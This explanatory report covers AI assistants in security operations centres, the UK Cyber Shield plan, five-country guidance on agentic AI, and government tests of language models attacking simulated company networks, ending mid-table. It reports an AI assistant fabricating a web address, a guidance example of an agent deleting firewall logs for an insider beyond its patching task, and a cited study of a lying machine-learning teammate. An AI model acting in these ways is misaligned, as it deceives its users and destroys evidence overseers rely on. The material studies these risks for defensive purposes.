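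Six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. They kept at least part of its text on 91% of the tickets, but accepted its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. On 34 tickets they deleted its proposed action and filed the report without one, usually keeping the rest of the draft.

Many of these disagreements were about what is normal at a university. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about encrypted tunnels, which look suspicious but are ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew how common these tunnels were, but the Companion had no way to look that up.

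Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so it is unclear how often the analysts were right to overrule the Companion. Their changes were nearly always toward "harmless". They made its verdict more serious on two tickets and never added an action it had not proposed. This may reflect good local judgement, but the same pattern would appear if analysts who were used to false alarms sometimes dismissed a real attack.

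Banstola and colleagues found one clear error and one fabrication. The Companion mistook a malware sample cited in the alert's background notes for one on the user's machine. It also named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered the fabrication only by asking where the address had come from.

The three heaviest users said the Companion saved them time, and the researchers put the saving at 30–50%. The recorded times support this for two of them. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, having earlier estimated that a ticket took 15 minutes by hand. The third user took a median of 20.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones, so that user's saving is hard to confirm. The analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have chosen ones that suited it.

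Microsoft researchers Bono, Grana and Xu compared how incident resolution times changed at 89 organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot and 88 similar ones that did not, using 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. Adopters resolved incidents 30.13% faster in their third month using it than the comparison group's trend would predict. There was no significant difference in the first two months.

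All three researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the product. They acknowledge the main weakness, which is that an organisation may buy Copilot at the same time as it hires more analysts. The result is also only just statistically significant, and it was not significant in one of their alternative analyses. Bono and colleagues did not measure whether the incidents ended with the right verdict, so an analyst who accepted every suggestion without checking would look very productive.

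Other estimates are similar. Bono and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory trial of the same product in which people finished security tasks 23% faster, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists a small evaluation in which a prototype cut investigation time by 37%. Assistants probably save time, but a different kind of study is needed to find out whether they help analysts make better decisions.

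### When advice helps and when it hurts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, ran such a study, again for Microsoft and on a Microsoft product. He gave 167 professional analysts from outside the company 25 real emails each that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and asked them to decide which were malicious. He randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The first, of 52, worked through the emails in random order without help. The second, of 56, saw the emails the agent had judged malicious first, and saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short reason for it. The third, of 59, got the same order as the second but did not know that an agent had produced it.

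The agent had made no mistakes on the emails Bono drew from, so he planted some. In each queue, the agent appeared to call one malicious email harmless and one harmless email malicious, with a plausible reason for each. The analysts who saw the verdicts also knew the agent's supposed accuracy, which was 80% when it called an email malicious and 95% when it called one harmless.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Judged correctly without the agent | Judged correctly with the agent |
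|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Right | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Right | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 83% | 54% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant and the other two are not. Advice helped analysts recognise harmless emails, but it also led them to miss more of the malicious emails that the agent had called harmless. They missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. This is automation bias, and it occurred even though the analysts were professionals who were paid more for accurate answers and knew the agent made mistakes.

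At the rates in the table, analysts without the agent wrongly flagged about 7 of the 20 harmless emails in each queue, and analysts with it flagged about 3. Both groups missed about 0.9 of the 5 malicious ones. The advice therefore cut false alarms by more than half and barely changed the number of missed attacks, although it changed which attacks were missed. The advice would be even more useful if the agent missed fewer than one malicious email in five.

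Bono goes further and argues that the agent should close emails it judges harmless by itself, as the product already did, because analysts tend to agree with those judgments and so gain little by looking at the emails. When the agent did this and made no errors, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the group without it. They found 3.1 times as many when the agent made the planted errors and a higher share of the emails was malicious. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the emails that analysts no longer had to read.

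The agent saves time, but the case for dropping human review altogether is weaker. Analysts biased by seeing the agent's verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had cleared, and nobody would catch these if the agent closed emails alone. Analysts who did not see the verdict caught 83%. This suggests a compromise in which analysts review a sample of the closed emails without seeing the verdict, which would take less work than reviewing every email. They would raise many false alarms, since unaided analysts flagged about a third of the harmless emails.

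The trial suggests that analysts would also miss attacks in the base-rate example. When the agent correctly called an email malicious, analysts still judged it harmless 12% of the time. At that rate, they would miss 1.1 of the 9.5 real attacks passed on each day, about twice as many as the assistant misses. They might miss more, because only 9% of their queue would be real attacks, while most of the emails at the front of the queue in the trial were malicious.

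Evidence from other fields suggests that expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

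*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and all four of those gave experts tasks that matched their own work. The survey suggests that participants with no stake in the task have little incentive to check the advice. That may explain part of the pattern, but Bono's analysts were paid to do something close to their normal work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

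People can also trust advice too little. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged security recommendations from reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. They tended to disagree with a recommendation when they thought it came from an AI. Those who knew more about security were more inclined to agree.

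### People and agents in defence games

Games let researchers study how people respond to an active opponent. For *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, Du, Prebot and Gonzalez at Carnegie Mellon University had people and a cognitive model carry out the same defence. They adapted the scenario from one in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges. The model is based on a theory that people learn from experience by recalling what happened in similar situations when they face a choice. The comparison was groundwork for agents that could work with people, and the group has since studied teams of people and cognitive agents in a defence game.

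Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, tested whether information from an automated defender helps a human one. They recruited 83 people who worked in software and IT services, and analysed results from the 80 who finished a 40-round game. In each round, a player chose one of six points in a network to protect while a learning attacker chose one to attack. Half the players saw probabilities for how the attack might develop, from the model that one of the automated defenders used.

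The forecasts made no reliable difference to how much data the players protected. Even in the last ten rounds, when the attacker had mostly stopped choosing at random, the gap was only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment could have missed a benefit, though. The attacker could compromise at most one point per round, which kept every score high, and the experiment was too small to detect anything but a fairly large effect. Players also chose which version of the game to join, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

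Unlike the automated defenders, the players were more likely to protect the same point again after a success than after a failure. An attacker that noticed this habit could exploit it, and an assistant might help players more by warning them about it than by giving them more numbers.

Aref and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of many experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, mainly when the task was to make a decision. They also cite a 2025 experiment in which a machine-learning teammate that lied could lower a team's score over successive rounds. The second finding is a reason for security centres to protect the assistant itself from intruders.

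*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, by Blakely, Billings and colleagues, describes the closest thing to a field test, held in Estonia. The researchers gave a prototype defence agent to three of six teams, chosen at random. Each team monitored a simulated local power grid while competing with the others. The researchers compared the teams' own reports and how long their systems stayed up. Random assignment strengthens the design, but with three teams in each group, one unusually good team could decide the result.

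### Do the usual remedies work?

Explanations have so far done little to correct misplaced trust. In Bono's study, analysts had a written reason for every verdict but still missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had cleared. One practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues pointed out that a language model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer, and another said that the sources it cites are not always reliable.

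*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of experiments, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The Companion's history fits that finding. At first it described its search results in words, and analysts used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then had it attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Its investigations stayed the same, but in the last four weeks analysts used it on 47.9% of the centre's tickets. They could trust the screenshots because the language model produced only text and could not make them up.

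The screenshots may not be the only reason for the better results, since the researchers also improved the report's layout and analysts learned to write their own instructions for the Companion. Still, evidence that an analyst can check at a glance seems more useful than a well-written argument, although it can't show the analyst anything the assistant never looked for.

Confidence scores help only if they are accurate. Aref and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which showing an AI's confidence improved results when the AI was well calibrated (right about as often as its scores implied) and worsened them when it was not. Even an accurate score is of little use if it is the same for every alert. In the base-rate example, the assistant is right about 99.995% of the alerts it closes, but showing that figure beside every closed alert would not help an analyst find the attack the assistant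 missed. A useful score has to be noticeably lower for the alerts the assistant is more likely to get wrong.

A third remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. However, it also gives up most of the time the assistant was meant to save. Singh and colleagues also note the risk that people will ignore good advice. A centre could reserve this remedy for alerts where a mistake would do serious harm, such as the one about the login to the payroll server.

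### Matching autonomy to the task

Several researchers have proposed deciding job by job how much an agent may do alone. Malatji (2025), in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, starts from version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework published by NIST, the American standards institute. The NIST framework divides security work into six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), which are split into 106 subcategories. Malatji matches the subcategories to four kinds of agent. Reactive agents respond immediately to events, cognitive agents plan and reason, learning agents improve with experience, and hybrid agents combine designs. An organisation then chooses between assisted, augmented and fully autonomous operation, depending on how mature its security is, how complex the task is and how much risk it will accept.

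For the payroll alert, working out what the login means would belong to "detect", and locking the account to "respond". An organisation new to such tools might have an agent assist with both, and later let a reactive agent lock accounts by itself. The framework is a useful checklist because a buyer has to state which job the agent is for. But Malatji validated it only on paper. It also sorts work by type, while the trial results suggest that the consequences of an undetected error matter more. Ranking and closing alerts both belong to "detect", but an analyst can still find an alert the assistant ranked too low, and will probably never see one it closed.

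*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* makes a similar proposal. It maps 29 jobs in a security centre to four roles for agents and adds a thirtieth job, working with and overseeing the agents. This addition is sensible because any estimate of what an assistant saves should account for the hours spent checking it. In *Adapt and Overcome*, 103 people read short scenarios about an AI teammate in incident response. Their answers supported adjusting its autonomy at each stage according to how formal and predictable the team's work is. Because these were opinions about imagined situations, they show what people might accept but don't establish what would work.

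Practitioners disagree about how much of the response to an alert should be automated. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that delay is a greater risk than wrongly locking an account, which is "not a big deal" because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another considered any automated response too risky. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The payroll login could easily set off such an alert.

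Autonomy can also increase without anyone deciding that it should. One manager described how people come to trust a model in daily life, then skip a review at work because the last few were fine, and keep skipping reviews until the model is making decisions and "we are not even noticing it". By the last two weeks of the university study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

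## The UK Cyber Shield plan: handing defensive action to agents

Cyber Shield is a British government programme to build AI agents that would find weaknesses in the country's most important computer systems and eventually fix them without waiting for a person. The assistants in security centres mostly leave the final action to an analyst. The government wants organisations to let agents take some of those actions too, because it expects attackers using AI to move faster than people can respond.

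### Red agents, blue agents and their owners

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is developing Cyber Shield with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In May 2026, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced a blueprint for protecting sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. She wanted the system to be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC's fuller plan followed in July but gave no timeline, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

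The plan pairs red agents, which probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses, with blue agents, which defend those systems in real time. In the payroll case, a red agent might find that the server accepts logins from abroad with only a password. A blue agent could then require a second proof of identity, and the red agent could try again to check that the change worked.

The agents would be federated, meaning that each organisation would control its own but they would cooperate and share what they learn. For example, a blue agent at a water company could warn one at a hospital about an intruder. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that the agents would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. They might also run national operations on behalf of the UK, which could cause conflicts over authority. For instance, a national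 operation might block a web domain that a hospital depends on. The hospital would need to be able to refuse the block to keep full control of its agent, but refusing would leave a gap in the block.

The NCSC lists six things that Cyber Shield needs.

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI | Agents that owners trust to make significant changes to live systems |
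| Federated agents | Secure cooperation between agents that different organisations control |
| Vulnerability discovery and mitigation | Finding and dealing with flaws faster than people could |
| Coordinated detection and response | Sharing warnings across organisations to detect and contain intruders |
| National scanning | Automated checks of important UK internet addresses for exposed weaknesses |
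| National mitigation | Rapid countermeasures across the country, such as blocking known malicious domains |

Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, according to The Record, but fully autonomous fixing does not. The NCSC therefore plans to start by finding weaknesses and move towards automated fixes, as Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* explains. It will test the first tools with network defenders in government and critical sectors.

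In October 2026 the government gave Cyber Shield £60 million, including a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). It also promised to look into a regulatory sandbox, where organisations could try out agentic security tools under supervision. The announcement did not specify when the tools would go into use or how far they would act without human oversight. The National Cyber Action Plan, published on 9 December, includes the first phase of Cyber Shield among the country's defences.

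### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

In September 2026, two months after publishing the plan, the NCSC warned organisations not to rely on agentic defence yet. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, made the case in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

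An attacker mostly faces technical questions, such as whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection. The answer is usually clear, because the attacker can see whether the exploit worked or the malware contacted its operator. An agent can try something, see the result and try again, and the attacker usually loses little if an attempt fails.

A defender often has no such signal. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) recounts the argument that defence "doesn't always have a clear success state". A quiet network may mean that the defence worked, that nobody attacked, or that the intruder is hiding. The defender also experiments on systems that people are using, so a patch can cut the connection that staff use to work from home, and a new firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Chismon says that to some board members, a defensive mistake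 that stopped the company's IT would look much like a successful attack, except that they could complain to whoever was responsible for the mistake. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

Much of the delay in defence also comes from getting other people to agree. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists the NCSC's examples: finding the budget to replace an old server, persuading whoever runs a system to allow time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. An agent can write the firewall rule in seconds, but the sales department, for example, may still have to accept the risk.

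Experiments with trained defenders support Chismon's view. The agents learned using information about the attacker that the simulators provided but no real network does. In the Swedish test, they did more harm than the payroll attack would have done alone.

The asymmetry is weaker for some kinds of defence. A team can check a software patch by running the exploit again and then testing whether the program still works, which gives an agent the same sort of feedback an attacker gets. The political problem returns when the patch has to be installed on a hospital's live systems. The NCSC has also been more hopeful elsewhere. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, an announcement by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of joint work with the NCSC, describes foundations that would help defenders keep an advantage as AI improves.

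The expected wave of attacks had not clearly arrived either. Martin reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Very fast attacks also predate today's AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, ransomware that spread from network to network by itself and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. It struck in 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, so organisations that had installed the patch did not need a faster response.

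Chismon's advice is to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports about threats for human analysts. For anything more ambitious, he proposes judging an automated action by five criteria:

- reach, or how many systems it touches
- impact, or how much it changes them
- criticality, or how important those systems are
- predictability, or how sure the organisation can be of the result
- reversibility, or how easily someone can undo it

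The glosses on the first four terms are plain readings of the words. According to Heaton, the NCSC thinks it is safest to start automating where the tool advises a person, covers a limited set of systems and is easy to undo. Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and the NCSC promised a research agenda on the problem. Chismon writes that, in the meantime, organisations "cannot risk just waiting for agentic defence to roll in and protect them".

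### What practitioners doubt

The security specialists quoted by Computer Weekly generally welcomed Cyber Shield but doubted that organisations could use it soon. A director at Illumio, a security company, said that many of the organisations the country depends on have old equipment and patch slowly, so their defence "won't operate at true machine speed in practice". He also worried about the cost for public bodies. The NCSC acknowledges in its plan that the project "faces significant delivery challenges" and that government cannot build it alone.

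Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would fix the weaknesses that a large scanner found, or whether they would "simply disappear into the abyss". This seems the most serious of the doubts, because the plan is furthest along in finding flaws. By October, according to Stan, AI tools had turned up 500 flaws in some public-sector systems that nobody had known about. The government is also spending £70 million on a separate centre to find more. If the people who approve and install fixes can't keep up, an organisation could know about more of its weaknesses without being much better protected.

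Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, which tests companies' defences, argued that most organisations are breached because of weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems. He said that these are often failures of process that an AI agent would not flag. His second claim is weaker than his first. Martin reports that AI models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A red agent could therefore probably find many of the simple weaknesses Jepson describes, though people would still have to get staff to stop sharing passwords.

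Pete Luban of AttackIQ, another security company, agreed that advanced defence is of little use while basic weaknesses remain, but said defenders can't wait for AI-driven attacks to mature before they adapt. The government has since taken a similar line. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan treats basic security in every organisation as the most important step and Cyber Shield as one of several national defences. Improving basic security may also be slow, since fewer than 15 of the large companies in the FTSE 350 index signed the government's cyber resilience pledge when it launched in July, although ministers had written to all 350.

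### The five-country guidance

The NCSC had already helped to write stricter advice on agents in general. It is one of the six agencies, from five countries, that wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the American cyber security agency, CISA (2026), announced on 1 May. The guidance, by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners, recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad access to critical systems.

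On **privileges**, the guidance tells organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. Especially powerful permissions should be temporary, and the system should check them each time the agent uses them. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions. One of the guidance's examples involves an agent that closely resembles a blue agent. An organisation gives it broad access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both, deleting the evidence. Installing patches doesn't require deleting logs, so narrower permissions would have prevented the damage even if the agent had still tried to comply.

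**Logging** should cover the agent's tool calls, decisions and permission changes, as well as its final output. Agents should not be able to edit the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The agencies acknowledge that complete records can be so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to find what matters. They suggest combining automated analysis with human review. This helps, but the automated analysis may also need checking.

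For **reversibility**, the guidance recommends ways to undo a completed task and to return a misbehaving agent to an earlier, trusted version. These are different safeguards, since restoring last week's version of a blue agent would not bring back the records that today's version deleted. The agencies advise organisations to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until standards mature.

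Agents should get human approval before taking high-impact actions or actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Designers or operators decide which actions need approval. The guidance allows several agents to approve an action together when the stakes are moderate, but when the stakes are high, a person should also approve it. Agreement between agents offers less protection if they all run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

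Read strictly, this advice rules out much of what Cyber Shield is meant to do. A power station is a critical system, and the NCSC wants owners to authorise agents to make "significant real-time changes", as quoted in ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. The advice and the plan are compatible only if agents earn more autonomy over time. The guidance allows for this, recommending that organisations expand an agent's access in stages and reduce it after failures.

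The federated design adds another risk because, according to the guidance, one compromised agent can spread false information to others that trust it. If a hospital's agent wrongly reported that a cloud provider was attacking it, agents elsewhere might block the provider too. Cyber Shield would need a way for each organisation to check a shared warning before acting on it, but these checks would take up some of the time that sharing was meant to save.

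### Why nobody can approve everything

Companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), so human approval is not always the right safeguard. Suppose 1,000 agents each propose 20 changes a day, and each change takes a person two minutes to review. Reviewing all 20,000 would take about 667 hours, or 83 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers might also see so many harmless requests that they start approving them without reading, which is another example of automation bias.

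The five-country guidance does not call for this, though. If only 1% of those changes were high-impact, there would be 200 requests a day, which one person could review in less than seven hours. The practical disagreement is therefore about which changes need review. In its interim guidance of August 2026, the NCSC similarly tells organisations to begin by deciding how much autonomy each agent needs (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). The more freely an agent acts, the stronger the other controls must be.

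Sorting actions by impact leaves one hard case, when an action is both dangerous and urgent. The attack may succeed while the agent waits for approval, but an agent that acts without approval may cause an outage as bad as the attack.

### Which actions to delegate first

Three criteria are enough to separate most defensive actions. The first, reversibility, appears in both the five-country guidance and Chismon's list. The second, scope, corresponds to what Chismon calls reach, though what he calls criticality also matters, since one server can be more important than a hundred laptops. The third, the harm caused by delay, comes from the argument for Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the NCSC's warning that work that once took attackers weeks "can now take minutes".

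Chismon's five criteria all concern the harm an action might do. They leave out the harm that delay might do, so an organisation that used only those five would tend to delegate too little when an attack was moving fast.

| Action | Reversibility | Scope | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | Remove the rule in seconds | Usually one connection or service | High if an intruder is copying data through it |
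| Isolate a laptop | Reconnect it in minutes, though its user loses some work | One person | High if malware is spreading from it |
| Take a hospital server offline | Reconnecting it cannot undo delayed treatment | Every ward that uses it | Possibly very high, because the attack may also stop treatment |

A rough calculation shows how the criteria combine. Let p be the chance that an alert is a real attack, H the harm done by a mistaken action before someone reverses it, and D the extra damage a real attack does while the agent waits for approval. Assume that the person then makes the right decision. Acting immediately has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H, and waiting has an expected cost of p × D. Acting is better when

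p > H / (H + D)

The numbers below are invented, and assume that a person takes half an hour to respond.

| Action | Harm if mistaken (H) | Damage from waiting (D) | Act alone if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Isolate a laptop | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Take a hospital server offline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 33% |

In the earlier example of a security centre with 10,000 alerts a day, about 9% of the alerts the assistant passed on were real attacks. At that rate, an agent should block the address or isolate the laptop by itself, but ask before it touches the hospital server. Delay is most harmful for the server, but that decision is still the worst of the three to delegate because a mistake there does so much damage.

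The calculation treats each alert separately, which can be misleading. If the agent isolated a laptop for each of the 109 alerts, it would needlessly cut off about 100 people a day. The benefit would still exceed the harm on these numbers, 950 points to 400, but staff would probably demand that somebody turn the agent off. Chismon describes this kind of political problem. A daily limit on isolations, after which the agent has to ask for approval, would reduce protection somewhat but might keep people willing to use the agent. It would also limit the damage if an attacker learned to trigger false alarms.

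Whether an action should be automated can depend on its scope. A company that wrongly blocks an IP address may lose contact with a supplier. If Cyber Shield blocked the same address nationally, and thousands of harmless websites shared it, the harm could be thousands of times greater. The block would be just as easy to remove, but someone would first have to notice the mistake. National blocking therefore needs stronger evidence than local blocking, even though the NCSC presents it as a routine example of automation.

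It is less clear whether a blue agent should patch systems without approval. An organisation can often remove a bad patch but can't always predict what the patch will break, so patching does poorly on Chismon's predictability criterion. Delay also does less harm when nobody is exploiting the flaw yet. The agent could install the patch on a few unimportant machines first and ask for approval before installing it more widely.

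Disconnecting the hospital server is a hard decision because it can be both dangerous and urgent. The agent could take a smaller step by itself, such as cutting the server's connection to the internet while wards continue to use it, and call the person on duty. Managers could also decide in advance what evidence would justify disconnecting it completely. If the server had begun encrypting patients' records in the middle of the night, the chance of an attack would be far above 33%, and half an hour's wait could be disastrous. The five-country guidance requires "prior human approval" for an action like complete disconnection. Before switching the agent on, the hospital would need to decide whether a standing instruction counts as approval if it was written months earlier by someone who knew nothing of the attack.

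## Offensive agents tested with permission

Organisations pay people to break into their systems because it is the most direct way to find out whether somebody else could. This is called penetration testing, and the red agents in the Cyber Shield plan would automate part of it. If an inspection finds that a company's payroll server lacks an update, a penetration test can show that a stranger could use the gap to reach the salary files. That gives the company a better reason to interrupt payroll for the repair than the missing update alone.

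A penetration tester uses attacking agents, as criminals and spies do, but with the consent of the systems' owner. The owner agrees beforehand which systems the tester may touch, what the tester must not do to them, and who can stop the test.

Over two weeks, staff at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used several language models to look for unsafe settings in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several real faults, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

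An agent can give a human tester a list of suspected weaknesses, most serious first, with evidence for each and suggestions about where to look next. For the payroll company, the list might rank a forgotten account that can open salary files above an outdated printer. The evidence should let the tester confirm that the account still works, and the agent might suggest examining another server that the same department runs. The tester decides which findings are real and worth pursuing, and the owner decides what to fix and when.

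The report is therefore decision support, but the agent has to act on the network to produce it. A careless penetration test can take a service down, whereas mistakes by the Companion, the read-only assistant at the university security centre, mostly wasted analysts' time.

### Simulated company networks

AISI tests how far agents get without human help on cyber ranges, which are isolated networks built for practising attack and defence. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest range in every run they completed.

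The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route built in for the models to find, so they had to find one its builders had not intended.

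| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours reported in headlines was the time GPT-6.2 Astra took on its fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, so the test measured the model's ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

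A mistake in the set-up also helped the models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they could reach more internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. AISI says the models effectively began as intruders who already had a foothold. The result is therefore stronger evidence that they can take over a company's network from inside than that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately.

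A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a Chinese model with one from the American company Anthropic. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. On Doing Life, a range with basic protections such as live antivirus, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

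### Scoring a 32-step intrusion

AISI scores partial success, for example on an older range called The Last Ones. It divided the attack into 32 steps, from first surveying the network to fully controlling it, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them all. A model's score for each attempt is the number of steps it completes within a fixed budget. AISI reports the average score and the number of attempts that completed all 32 steps.

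AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The number of attacks a model completes can change much faster than its underlying skill. If every step has the same chance of success and one failure ends the attempt, a 96.3% chance at each step gives a 30% chance of completing all 32 steps, because 0.963³² ≈ 0.30. Raising the chance at each step to 98.4% doubles the chance of finishing to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows why a model can go from rarely finishing to usually finishing within months.

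AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in the spring a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, though with so few attempts some of the gain over the earlier version could be luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which suggests that range is much harder.

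AISI also sets shorter tests called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Each challenge tests only one of the many skills that an attacker must use in sequence during an intrusion.

AISI said it could not tell from its April results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because its ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) nevertheless says that the model "struggled to penetrate a hardened, actively defended environment", a test that AISI's own post does not describe.

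In April, the model did fail Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence that it can't attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

The best models still fail some of the time against real products. The evaluator Irregular challenged GPT-6 Astra to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates.

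| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the model that solved Zero Energy in every completed run failed most of the medium and hard challenges. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for an agent.

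### Ten professionals and a live university network

Unlike the tests above, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents and people on the same computer science networks at a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets and were in use at the time.

The researchers recruited ten professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also tested six existing agents and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, and a separate component checks each finding before the researchers receive it. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

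Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical complexity:

score = Σ (severity + complexity)

Severity ran from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. Complexity was the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the tester confirmed the flaw but did not exploit it, the formula subtracted a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding all of it. A flaw that scored 5 for severity, 4 for detection and 5 for exploitation would earn 14 points if exploited and 8 if only confirmed.

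The table shows the top four of the fifteen testers with any findings, and the remaining agents.

| Place | Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
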